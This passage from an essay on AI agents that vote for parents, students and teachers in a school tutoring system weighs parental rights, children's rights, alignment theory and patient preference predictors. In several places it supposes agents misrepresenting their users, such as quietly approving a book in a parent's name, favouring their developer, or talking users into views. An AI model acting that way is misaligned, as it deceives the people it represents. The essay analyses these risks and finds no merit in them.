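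History gives these writers some support. In a 2025 concurring opinion, the American judge Clarence Thomas recalls a 1922 Oregon law that required children between 8 and 16 to attend public schools. The state's lawyers said it needed the power to Americanise new immigrants, and many people at the time saw Catholic schools as a threat. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1925. What schools have wanted to do with such power is a reason to be cautious about letting one overrule Marta.

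The claim that parents know best is partly factual, and research on parents' and children's reports supports it only in some areas. Marta knows about the grandfather but knows less about the lab partner. The argument against the state doesn't quite fit this case, because it was Leo who asked for the debate. That argument limits what officials may impose on a family, but it doesn't establish what a mother may impose on a fourteen-year-old.

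Defenders of parents can reply that the tutoring system belongs to the school, and that a school takes a side if it answers every question a child asks. This argument is stronger for young children, but a school that blocks the debate also takes a side.

### The UN Convention

Article 5 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) requires states to respect the right and duty of parents to provide "appropriate direction and guidance" as children exercise their own rights. That guidance must be consistent with the child's "evolving capacities". So Marta's authority is real, but its purpose is to help Leo use his own rights, and it should loosen as he grows up.

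Article 12 gives children like Leo a right to be heard, but not to make the final decision. *The Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a plain-language summary by the Swedish children's organisation Unga Örnar, explains that children who can form their own views have the right to express them on all matters affecting them, and that the state must take their age and maturity into account. In court and administrative proceedings, the child may speak "either directly, or through a representative", according to the text reproduced by the World's Children's Prize.

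In a 2009 general comment, the UN committee that monitors the treaty recommended hearing children directly wherever possible. It also said that a representative must convey the child's views correctly and serve only the child's interests. A fourteen-year-old who has just typed a question into a tutoring system is easy to hear directly. An AI agent that Marta set up, or that the school paid for, would need some protection from both Marta and the school to meet the committee's standard for a representative.

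The Convention's weakness is that neither article specifies an age or who should judge a child's capacities. Marta may sincerely think fourteen is too young. A tutoring system that has watched Leo work for two years could probably produce a maturity score, and a busy school might welcome one, but his mother's authority would then end on the basis of a number that nobody in the family could check. Fixed ages would be cruder, but much easier for the family to challenge.

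### Mahmoud v. Taylor

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) involved a dispute of this kind, though with younger children. Muslim and Christian parents objected to five storybooks with gay and transgender characters that the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, had approved for kindergarten through fifth grade. The board at first notified parents and let them withdraw their children from lessons that used the books. Within a year it stopped, saying the growing number of requests would disrupt classes. The parents asked for a temporary order restoring the arrangement while their lawsuit continued.

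The parents won six to three. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a government burdens parents' religious exercise when it requires their children to receive instruction that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they wish to pass on. He thought the books posed this threat because they presented some views as things to celebrate and others as things to reject, and because the board had told teachers how to correct children who disagreed. The board already let parents withdraw their children from sex education, which weakened its claim that it could not do the same for lessons using these books.

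The order required the board to tell the parents in advance and excuse their children. It gave them no control over what other children read, and Alito stressed that they were not asking to micromanage the curriculum. This distinction is important for a stakeholder system because a parent's agent could have a veto over one child's lesson without having a vote on other children's lessons. The Advisory Governance Layer lets a parent's agent vote but gives it no veto.

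Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution protects people from being made to act against their faith, and that mere exposure to an idea does not violate that protection. She listed earlier religious objections to lessons on evolution, yoga and women's achievements outside the home. If each of these entitled parents to be notified and to withdraw their children, she wrote, schools would face impossible administrative work, and some would quietly drop any material likely to draw objections.

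Agents would change both arguments. A tutoring system can give one student a different reading without anyone leaving the room, so a school could no longer say that withdrawals were too disruptive. But agents would also let parents object with almost no effort. A parent now has to notice a book and write to the school, while an agent could check every paragraph of every lesson overnight. Software companies might well respond by removing whatever the agents flagged, and children whose parents had no objection would lose it too.

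The ruling would not settle Leo's case. The Court said that the children's age is highly relevant and that courts should ask whether a school presents its material neutrally. A debate with a Christian on one side, for a fourteen-year-old, is very different from a storybook that a teacher reads to five-year-olds. But age isn't decisive, because the ruling relies heavily on *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which Amish parents won the right to withdraw children of about Leo's age from school altogether.

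More importantly, the parents in Maryland objected to lessons that the school required, but nobody is requiring Leo to read anything. The Court's test protects the beliefs that parents wish to instil and doesn't depend on what their children want. In *Yoder*, Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had not found out what most of the children wanted. The UN Convention would make children's wishes central, but the United States has never ratified it.

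### What each agent should say

The theories were not written for software, so the table shows one reasonable way to apply each of them to Leo's request.

| Position | Marta's agent | Leo's agent | Ruth's agent | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg | Says how the debate might affect him | Reports his request | Says whether it helps him to understand and choose | He reads it |
| Brighouse and Swift | Asks for a chance to discuss it with him | Reports his request | Says what he would learn | He reads it and they talk |
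| Gutmann | States her objection, and argues for a different school policy if she wants one | Reports his request | Gives a professional judgement, within that policy | He reads it |
| Stronger parental rights | Rejects it and need not say why | Reports his request, in case she reconsiders | Explains its value to Marta | He waits, unless she agrees |
| The UN Convention | Offers guidance that suits his age | Reports his view, or he speaks for himself | Says how he has handled similar material | He probably reads it, with some guidance |

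Leo's agent does almost the same thing in every row. The positions differ on how much his request should count, but none gives anyone a reason to misreport it. A school can therefore require accurate reports of what students say even before it settles who decides, and parents on either side of the argument could accept that requirement.

The five positions differ most in what they require of Marta's agent. Under strong parental rights, her rejection alone is enough. Under the other four, the agent needs her reasons, and it needs to know whether they concern her faith, Leo's grief or a guess about his tastes. The present design sends the negotiator a vote and a reference number, which suits only the strong parental rights position.

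The five positions in the table differ in more than their sympathy for teenagers, as reversing the case shows. Suppose Leo has become more devout than his mother, Marta, and asks to skip the unit on evolution, which she wants him to take. Feinberg's principle now counts against Leo, because skipping the unit would close off some of his future options. Those who favour parental authority would also make him take it, because Marta wants him to. The Convention still requires the school to hear his view. Anyone who gave Leo the debate only because he wanted it has to decide whether to let him skip the unit too.

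None of this helps families much if the school decides before involving them. *Would You Want an AI Tutor?* reports on focus groups with 24 American parents, many of whom had learned about their schools' AI tools after the decision or not at all. One said that the decision had been made "before onboarding the parents". Another had given consent and taken part throughout, so early involvement is possible. The researchers don't claim that these small groups represent parents in general.

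The same paper reviewed 38 earlier studies on what people think of language models in education. Students were in 82% of them and teachers in 32%, but none included parents, and the research concentrated on universities. The new focus groups included parents but no students. Before a school lets anyone's agent vote on a fourteen-year-old's reading, it could ask Marta, Leo and Ruth together what Marta's rule is for, when it should end, and how much of what Leo asks should be visible to his mother.

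## Whose values should an AI serve?

Marta, Leo and Ruth's agents are also shaped by other people's decisions. The school chooses how to combine the votes, a software company writes the agents' instructions, and another company trained the language model the agents run on. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, have long argued about whose values those should be. Much of their work concerns one assistant or one very powerful system, so it needs some adapting to fit a school where each person has an agent.

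### Six things an agent could follow

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, lists six things an AI might be aligned with. The table applies them to Ruth's request that her agent get her class more practice with graphs.

| What the agent follows | What it might ask for | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | As many graph exercises as it can get | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose |
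| Her intentions | Enough practice for the class to read graphs with ease | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Her revealed preferences | A drill, because she usually sets one | People make choices that harm them, or learn to expect little |
| Her informed preferences | A ready-made project that uses graphs | A rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt others |
| Her interests | Whatever leaves her least to mark | What benefits one person can wrong another |
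| Values | A lesson that is fair to all her students | People disagree about values, so someone has to choose |

The row about interests shows how a teacher differs from a patient. A surrogate can reasonably aim at what is good for the patient, but Ruth has a vote mainly because of what she knows about her students. Her workload deserves some weight, but an agent that voted to protect her free evenings and called that a teaching judgement would be misrepresenting her.

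Gabriel prefers values because a set of principles can combine the other targets. For example, an agent could follow Ruth's instructions unless they would harm somebody. But he thinks reasonable people will keep disagreeing about morality, and that even someone who found the true moral theory might not convince everyone else. Building that theory into AI would impose it on the people who weren't convinced. So he argues for finding a fair way to choose principles instead of searching for the correct ones.

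*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to build anything from. The paper instead defines a value as a criterion that a person uses in choosing and that isn't merely a means to something else, which is easier to ask people about. If Ruth described a lesson she was glad she chose, she might say she had looked for one in which the quiet students would talk. That would count as a value, whereas "takes ten minutes to prepare" probably would not.

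### Choosing principles fairly

Gabriel considers three ways to choose principles for AI. One is to look for principles that people might already agree on for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Marta and Ruth could both support a rule against mocking anyone's religion, Marta because of her faith and Ruth because frightened students don't ask questions. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising candidate for a global consensus of this kind.

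However, people who agree on a word may disagree about what it means. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but that their interpretations of these principles differed substantially. Companies had written the largest share of the documents. At Leo's school, everybody might vote for "fairness" and then discover that half of them meant the same lessons for everyone and the other half meant extra help for students who were behind.

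Another method, also from Rawls, is to consider what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be Leo probably wouldn't accept a rule under which students always lose. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe, and suggests more tentatively that they would want opportunities for human control and some priority for the worst off. The method is good for ruling out lopsided rules, but it would leave many others to choose from. Marta could also object that the veil hides her faith, which is her whole reason for caring about the evolution debate.

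The third method uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. Gabriel points out that its impossibility theorems rule out any method that meets every reasonable-looking condition. Developers are still better off knowing the faults of the rule they use. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that the field can help them deal with people who give a model conflicting guidance.

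*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes the cautious option of keeping only the rankings that everyone shares. When Marta, Leo and Ruth ranked four lessons, all three put the project and the reading above the worksheet and the quiz. The system could therefore drop the worksheet and the quiz, but it would have no basis for choosing between the project and the reading, so it would have to ask someone. It could do nothing with the evolution debate, because the family and the teacher agree on no ranking.

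### Who gains at whose expense

An agent can have sound principles and still work for the wrong party. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) considers four parties: the AI assistant, its user, its developer and society. It calls an assistant misaligned if the assistant disproportionately favours itself or its developer at the expense of the user or society, or if it favours the user over society or the reverse. An assistant is also misaligned if it harms the user or society and benefits nobody.

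Marta's agent could fail in most of these ways. It might approve lessons because its maker also publishes them, or get Leo so much of Ruth's time that she had none left for other children. It might also play down Marta's objections because the education ministry wanted every school to teach the same material.

Leo is hard to place in this scheme. Marta is the user of her agent, so he counts only as a member of society, although he is the one who has to do the lesson. If her agent kept the evolution debate from him, then under the four-party account, the harm to him would count the same as harm to any stranger. A version for schools would need a separate place for the person the decision is about.

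Much also depends on what "disproportionately" means. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that alignment means treating people's claims fairly, according to principles that come from fair processes and that developers can justify publicly. They think aiming to follow a user's intentions, or to be "helpful, honest and harmless", gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. This seems right for Marta and Leo, because an agent can't simply be helpful to two people who want opposite things.

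Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of assistants that people use over long periods, such as tutoring assistants, are in the position of a fiduciary. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has discretion over another person's important interests and has undertaken to act for that person. Users rely on developers but can't inspect how they trained or changed the system. Developers therefore owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can breach these duties without harming anyone. If a company tuned Marta's agent to keep her opening the app, the company would have a conflict of loyalty even if the agent cast every vote correctly.

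Lange thinks the duties fall on whoever controls the agent, so a school that decided when to override Marta's agent would owe her some of them too. But he leaves conflicts between users for later work, and a school system would have these from the first day. One company might supply agents to Marta, Leo and Ruth and owe loyalty to all three. Lawyers usually refuse to act for both sides of a dispute, but a school would probably buy all its agents from the same supplier.

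### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the common assumption that aligning an AI means making it satisfy people's preferences. Preferences change over time and differ between situations, and people construct them from their values and reasons. Ruth's preference for a drill on Thursday reflects her idea of a good lesson, the coming exam and how tired she is. That preference is useful evidence about her values, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think satisfying it should be an AI's ultimate aim.

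Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers have misdescribed their own methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate more highly. But the raters usually apply a standard for assistants, judging which answer is more helpful or less harmful rather than which one they personally like. Zhi-Xuan's group wants developers to apply such standards openly, by aligning each system with norms that suit its social role and that everyone affected has helped to negotiate.

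One proposal is that a general assistant should admit uncertainty about what a person wants and avoid carrying a preference from one situation into another without good grounds. It should also leave hard choices to the person, let their values change without manipulating them, and respect other people. Marta's agent broke the norm against carrying preferences over when it applied a rule about solitary videos to a conversation about rainfall.

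This is harder to apply to Ruth's agent because two roles are involved, hers as a teacher and the agent's as her representative. The norms of teaching might require Ruth to follow the national curriculum whether or not she likes it, but the norms of representation would require her agent to report accurately what she thinks of it. If designers gave the agent the norms of teaching, it would say what a good teacher ought to say and leave out Ruth's opinion whenever it differed, which would make it a role agent rather than a personal agent.

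Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem to allow for this, since they separate learning what a user prefers from learning how to assist that user. On this reading, Ruth's agent could report that she thinks the unit on energy is badly designed, and still vote only for lessons that cover it. The negotiated norms would govern how the agent used her opinion without changing the opinion itself. Parents would have a say in those norms, which Ruth might dislike, though people outside a profession often help set its rules.

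### The case for preferences

The preference-based view has a mathematical argument behind it. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, anyone who combines several people's preferences must do so by adding them up. The people and the AI must all choose consistently under risk, in the sense that expected utility theory defines, and the people must share the same beliefs about the facts. If the AI also prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, its score for an option x has to be

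U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Each U on the right is one person's score for the option, and each w is that person's weight. Suppose Marta scores a project 1 and a worksheet 0, Leo scores them 0.6 and 0.4, and Ruth scores them 0 and 1. If every weight is 1, the project wins 1.6 to 1.4. If Ruth's weight is 2 instead, the worksheet wins 2.4 to 1.6.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a decision-maker who was equally likely to turn out to be anyone. But equal weights mean little unless a point on Marta's scale is worth the same as a point on Ruth's, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's preferences can generally be compared in this way. They also doubt that everyone has a complete ranking of the options. Ruth may have no answer to whether an hour of her evening is worth more than a slightly better lesson.

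Defenders of preferences have some good replies. Preferences needn't be selfish or hasty, since Ruth can prefer a lesson because it is fair. Someone also has to set the norms, and if the people affected negotiate them, each person will presumably argue for the norms they prefer. And a profession can present what it finds convenient as a norm. Counting what people want, even crudely, gives people outside the profession some protection against that.

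Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people can agree on a few norms more easily than on how to weigh everyone's preferences. Where people can't agree, an AI could follow the norms they would hypothetically agree on. This second idea is less convincing, because someone has to guess what people would agree on, and models already struggle to predict what real people conclude after a discussion.

The two sides disagree less about everyday decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI can learn from preferences in narrow tasks, such as maths homework, where people readily trade one value against another. An agent could therefore learn from Ruth's past choices how long a problem set should be. It would need a better guide than past choices for the evolution debate, where Marta may not see her faith as something to trade against other values.

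Newer papers criticise the preference-based view on other grounds. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences could succeed by changing what people want. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that people's preferences, even when coherent, often drive societies towards dysfunction, and that AI should be accurate rather than flattering. That would be a good standard for an adviser, but a representative would be failing at its job if it improved Marta's opinions before passing them on to the school.

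### One model for people who disagree

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could serve people with different values. If 60 of 100 parents want more projects and 40 want more worksheets, a model could describe both positions, answer as a particular parent would when told to, or favour projects in 60% of its answers. The school might want both positions described in a newsletter, and a researcher simulating a survey might want answers that match the 60/40 split, but Marta's agent has to answer as Marta would. The paper also reports evidence that standard alignment training can make models' answers less representative of the range of opinion in a population.

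Such training usually pools many people's ratings, which already amounts to a vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual method is equivalent to the Borda count, the points system under which Marta's agent could gain by misreporting her ranking. Gabriel and colleagues add that pooling can leave minorities among the raters with little influence, and that the raters' views shape how a model treats people quite unlike them. The ratings also date from a particular moment and, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes, don't update after the model is released.

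Developers have tried asking the public for principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the ideas in the resulting list of principles, called a constitution, overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's, and did equally well in language and maths. In 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with the company's existing rules, and OpenAI changed some rules where they didn't.

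These results are encouraging, but they come from the easier part of the problem. The American participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, and the organisers left out statements that lacked broad support. A school can't skip such questions, because it has to decide whether Leo reads the debate. OpenAI also chose for itself which objections to act on.

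*Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that on questions where people reasonably disagree, crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutions neither justify an AI's answers nor make them politically legitimate. A thousand strangers who took part in a survey have no authority over Marta. Schools have an advantage here because many already answer to an elected board or a parents' council, which could adopt rules for the agents and change them after complaints.

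### How companies rank instructions

The two companies' documents show whose instructions usually take priority in an agent. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in the versions it published in late 2025, sets out a chain of command. OpenAI's most basic rules come first, and nobody else can override them. Its other system-level rules come second, followed by the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. Default guidelines come last, and developers and users can change them. Instructions the model finds in a document or receives from another program have no authority by default.

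Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build on the model), and then to users, though this order isn't strict. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should also always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

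In a school system, the software company would be the developer or operator, and the school's instructions would probably be included with the company's. Marta would be a user at best. If Leo were typing, her rules would just be text supplied by the company. If they were in an attached file, the model might treat them as information rather than instructions.

If the school told every agent not to oppose required books and Marta told hers to object to one, the school's instruction would normally take priority under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rankings. Under Anthropic's, the agent should also tell Marta that it can't register her objection. If it approved the book in her name without telling her, it would come close to deceiving her.

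Schools that rank the agents' votes would therefore have two rankings, one between the agents and one inside each agent. Marta's school could put parents at the top of the voting order, and her agent would still put the software company's instructions ahead of hers. Publishing these documents at least lets parents find this out, which improves on the private decisions that Gabriel and colleagues criticised in 2024. But both companies revise the documents, so the ranking inside Marta's agent could change without anyone at the school voting on it.

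### Does giving everyone an agent avoid the question?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people who disagree can run separate AI systems, provided that each system has little effect on others. Marta's personal agent could then serve Marta and Ruth's could serve Ruth, and nobody would have to decide whose values AI in general should serve. That arrangement would suit Leo's revision at home, but not a lesson that he takes with his whole class or one that his mother wants to stop.

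Someone also has to decide who gets an agent. If Leo's parents were separated, one agent for both might speak for whichever of them filled in the form. If each parent had an agent, some children would have two parental votes and others one. In the Advisory Governance Layer, the teaching assistant who sits beside Leo has no agent, and neither do the classmates who would share the lesson.

The design also needs rules about whose vote takes precedence. One rule is that teachers' pedagogical decisions supersede students' "convenience preferences". Uchoa and colleagues also suggest that institutional safety policies could override parents' content preferences and that federal accessibility requirements could come before efficiency. All three rules sound reasonable, largely because of how the losing side is described. Few people would argue, for example, that a student's convenience should come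 before good teaching.

But suppose that Leo asks to hear a text instead of reading it, and Ruth wants him to read. If he is being lazy, this is a matter of convenience and Ruth's decision stands. If he is dyslexic, it may be a matter of accessibility, and he should probably get the recording. The negotiation agent can't tell which is true, because it never receives the reasons. So a rule that puts good teaching ahead of convenience would, in practice, favor teachers over students whatever the student's reason for asking.

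Ranking someone first also doesn't guarantee that they get what they wanted. In the geometry example, the regulator vetoed the construction lesson to prevent social sorting, but the art lesson that replaced it wasn't abstract geometry either. Uchoa and colleagues continue the story some weeks later, when the oversight agent notices that students from similar backgrounds are consistently being steered away from abstract reasoning.

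*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on cases with several stakeholders, recommends some randomness in algorithmic decisions as an alternative to strict ranking. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If Ruth's claim to choose the lesson were twice as strong as Leo's, a strict ranking would give her all 30 disputed lessons, while a weighted lottery would give her about 20 and him about 10.

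For ordinary disagreements about the type of lesson, a lottery seems fairer to Leo than having him lose every time. It would also give Ruth some evidence about how he learns when he gets the type he wants. But a lottery would be a terrible way to apply a safety rule, and somebody would still have to judge how strong each claim was.

Agents built on the same model share its defaults, so a school could give 500 parents an agent each and still receive one company's opinion many times over.

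### When many people delegate

This is one of three risks that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, expect if people routinely delegate their judgement to AI. They define delegation as basing a consequential decision on an AI's output with little checking, comparison or thought. This definition excludes asking a chatbot for information but would clearly cover letting an agent vote unsupervised.

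People who delegate decisions to AI might decide more alike, lose some of their ability to decide for themselves, and absorb a model's values while thinking they were getting neutral information. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite earlier work on "algorithmic monoculture", which found that a shared algorithm can leave a group worse off even if it makes each member's decisions more accurate. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that delegation is widespread, since most studies measure what people intend or report, not how much they rely on AI when it matters. They also accept that AI advice could help people who have no other source of expertise.

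They are most worried about a feedback loop. Ruth might get used to the lessons her agent picks and begin to prefer them. Her next profile would record those preferences as hers, and future models might learn from such records. Developers can filter AI-written text out of their training data, but that wouldn't restore what Ruth would have thought without the agent. To measure this effect, a school would need to ask teachers and parents for their views before switching the agents on.

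Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest ways to tell when consultation has turned into delegation. Researchers could check how often people accept advice that conflicts with their earlier views, whether they still look for second opinions, and whether they are willing to justify a decision in their own words. A school could similarly ask Marta to explain one of her agent's votes occasionally.

They expect decisions to converge most when a few companies supply the models, the models give similar advice, and people have little access to other expertise. Those conditions will affect some families more than others. A parent with free afternoons can use an agent and also talk to Ruth, but a parent who works shifts may communicate with the school only through the agent. The second parent has more to gain from an agent and more to lose from a bad one, so a school that checks only some of its agents'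 votes should start with those cast for parents in that position.

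## Would an accurate agent be enough, or must people control what is said in their name?

Suppose the checks go well, and Marta's agent casts every vote as she would have. She could still complain that she never voted. She read about the rainfall project in a weekly summary, didn't hear Ruth explain it, and had no chance to change anyone's mind or her own.

### Taking part for its own sake

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) give six reasons to value democracy. Three apply whatever the group decides: people have equal standing, they authorise those who act for them and hold them to account, and they exercise civic virtue by taking part. The other three are practical: losers have a reason to accept the result, people change their views by dealing with one another, and the group can draw on what everyone knows.

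Lazar and Manuali doubt that current models can predict people reliably, but they ask what would follow if models could. They accept that accurate agents might represent people more faithfully than many politicians do, with little effort from voters. But they argue that nobody develops civic virtue by handing politics to software. Agents that work from an initial survey also treat people's preferences as fixed. Asking people again would solve that problem, but it wouldn't replace meeting someone who disagrees, seeing the question from their side and shifting your view. Lazar and Manuali think this kind of exchange is valuable in its own right, so they oppose automating it.

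They also worry about the losers, who have a reason to accept a majority vote because they can see how it worked, whereas nobody can properly inspect a language model's verdict. If Leo's school simply counts its agents' votes, anyone can recount a result of three to two, but the votes themselves are harder to check. If Tom loses, he may want to know whether the three people on the other side really hold the views their agents voted for.

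### Does a homework plan need a meeting?

Lazar and Manuali say that these values matter much more when a state uses its coercive power than when people decide how a chatbot should talk. Choosing Leo's homework is closer to the chatbot case. Voting on whether the tutoring system should assign twenty minutes of fractions or reading would do little to make Marta a better citizen. She had no say in such choices before the agents arrived, so delegating them doesn't reduce her control.

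But small choices add up. After 180 homework plans, the agents may have decided how much of a family's evening goes to schoolwork, a question worth discussing at a parents' meeting. Parents could vote on the general limit themselves and let the agents apply it to each plan.

The argument about civic virtue also seems stronger for Leo than for his mother. Marta already knows how to plan an evening and argue for what she wants, but Leo is supposed to be learning both, and an agent that negotiates his homework for him would deprive him of practice.

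Lazar and Manuali would rather use language models to help people before they decide, for example by translating or simplifying information for those who struggle with the national language. An agent could explain the homework proposals to a parent in Portuguese and then leave the vote to her.

### When the alternative is no voice

A father who works nights can't attend a meeting at six. If he would otherwise go unrepresented, he may not mind that sending an agent doesn't develop his civic virtue. Low and colleagues make this case for Habermolt, the website where agents deliberate for their users. They hope such agents could give people a say in decisions they would otherwise have no part in, including people who lack the time or access to participate.

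This argument is strong if the parents really would have been absent otherwise. But a school that receives 300 votes from agents has less reason to move the meeting to a Saturday or hire an interpreter, and some parents might have come if it had. Low and colleagues also warn that misrepresentation could distort decisions while creating the appearance of broad participation. When only twelve parents come to a meeting, the school can see how few took part. To keep that visible when agents vote, it could report separately how many votes parents cast themselves, how many they approved in advance and how many their agents cast alone.

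### Predicting what a patient would want

Medical ethicists have long debated whether an accurate prediction of what an unconscious patient would choose could replace the patient's own choice. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, pointed out that no written directive, however detailed, gives clear instructions for every situation. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor". As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, their values and the treatments they would want in hypothetical cases. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would choose.

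*Paediatric Preference Prediction* says that substituted judgement combines a question about what the patient would have decided with the ethical claim that others should follow that decision. A predictor can help only with the question. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes a common objection to Rid and Wendler's predictor, that decisions should reflect the patient's own values instead of correlations with race, age or social status.

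*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, 2024) responded by proposing a preference predictor tailored to the individual patient. The predictor would be a language model trained further on material such as the patient's emails, health records and questionnaire answers. The paper's example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A survey might show that most women like her would refuse tube feeding, while her own writing might suggest that she would accept it.

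Some critics say that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives often can't either. If a daughter correctly reports what her father recently told her he wanted, few people would object that she doesn't know why he wanted it. That reply is good for an agent that passes on someone's words but less convincing for one that infers a view the person never expressed, because reasons are then one of the few things anyone can check.

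Another objection is that people may care how others work out their preferences, as well as whether the answer is right. Someone might not want a life-or-death decision to rest on old social media posts, even if those posts correctly predicted what they would choose. Even Earp and colleagues, who propose the predictor, don't think accuracy is enough. They would let patients decide in advance whether to use it and which data it may draw on.

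In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer all the published criticisms they know of. Two sceptics, Starke and Jox, have since helped to build a prototype with different methods. It was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as human surrogates or slightly better. Other critics fear that families will find it hard to argue with a machine's direct answer. Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional and keep people responsible for the decision. They also point out that nobody can confirm any prediction with a patient who has lost capacity, so it makes sense to compare the available methods and use the best.

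That last argument doesn't apply to Marta, because the school can ask her. But Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion from two of their critics that a predictor could draft a patient's advance directive while the patient can still correct it. The same approach would suit Marta well, since her agent could draft her positions on next term's lessons and let her edit them before it voted on anything.

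Patients and surrogates seem to want control over different things. According to Earp and colleagues' 2024 paper, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what they would want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Marta, who is in both positions, might happily let an accurate agent report her own tastes but insist on speaking for herself about what is good for Leo.

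### Training a medical proxy

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) had fifteen people aged 40 or over try an agent of this kind. Participants told the agent which daily activities and goals of care they valued, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then decided whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation in five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. They made each choice before reading the agent's recommendation and its reasons.

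The participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of the 75 cases, or 86.7%. But in nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they then adopted its view. The agent matched their original choices in 56 cases, about 75%. Giving everyone the most common choice for each scenario would have matched 53, although nobody could have known those choices beforehand. The group is too small for firm conclusions, but information about the individuals seems to have improved the agent's accuracy very little.

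People may have had good reasons to change their minds. One participant felt the agent was training her to plan her care properly, and another said it gave her words for what she was feeling. A third thought it was too agreeable. The study can't show whether people in those nine cases learned something or gave in to a fluent explanation. Either way, if Marta's agent talked her into a view, her later agreement would be poor evidence that it had represented her correctly.

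The participants also disagreed about how much power the agent should have. One preferred the agent to relatives who might want her to live no matter what. Another trusted the agent because she had trained it, but still wanted a human witness, since it was "so cold when it's just me and the bot". A person in the room can also fail to represent someone's wishes faithfully. One man recalled that he panicked in his mother's last hours and told the doctor the wrong thing, although she had wanted a quiet death.

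### Who corrects their agent?

Habermolt's users can edit anything their agents write, but of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had ever revised one.

The other 83 may have been satisfied or indifferent, or may never have looked, so the figure alone doesn't show whether their agents were good or just neglected. Low and colleagues could find out by showing each of a random sample of these users an opinion their agent expressed and asking whether they agree with it.

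Timing may also affect how often people correct their agents. In the medical workshops, nine of the 15 participants changed at least one preference within five rounds. But they were paid volunteers in a room with researchers, and the system invited them to reconsider after every case. Habermolt, by contrast, sends a weekly email about one recent action. A school would probably get more corrections from Marta by asking her about a particular lesson while she was already using the app.

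When users did correct their agents, the changes mostly went into the agent's memory, where they affected its later opinions but not those it had already written in similar deliberations. If Marta added in March that video calls with other children are fine, every vote her agent had cast against them since September would stay in the record unless she found and changed each one, which would take more work the more active the agent had been.

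The platform also couldn't distinguish a correction from a change of mind. If Marta's agent misread her in January, its vote that month was wrong, but if she changed her mind in March, the vote was right when the agent cast it and should probably stand. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which happened.

They also looked at 15 critiques users sent to their agents, about half of them after an email flagged risky opinions for review. Some users softened claims that were too strong, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others added a position the agent had left out or asked for simpler language. Some of these problems may have come from Habermolt's own instructions, which told agents to open with a clear claim, avoid hedging and not present both sides, presumably to prevent bland opinions. An agent that follows them can sound distinctive by expressing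 more certainty than its user has.

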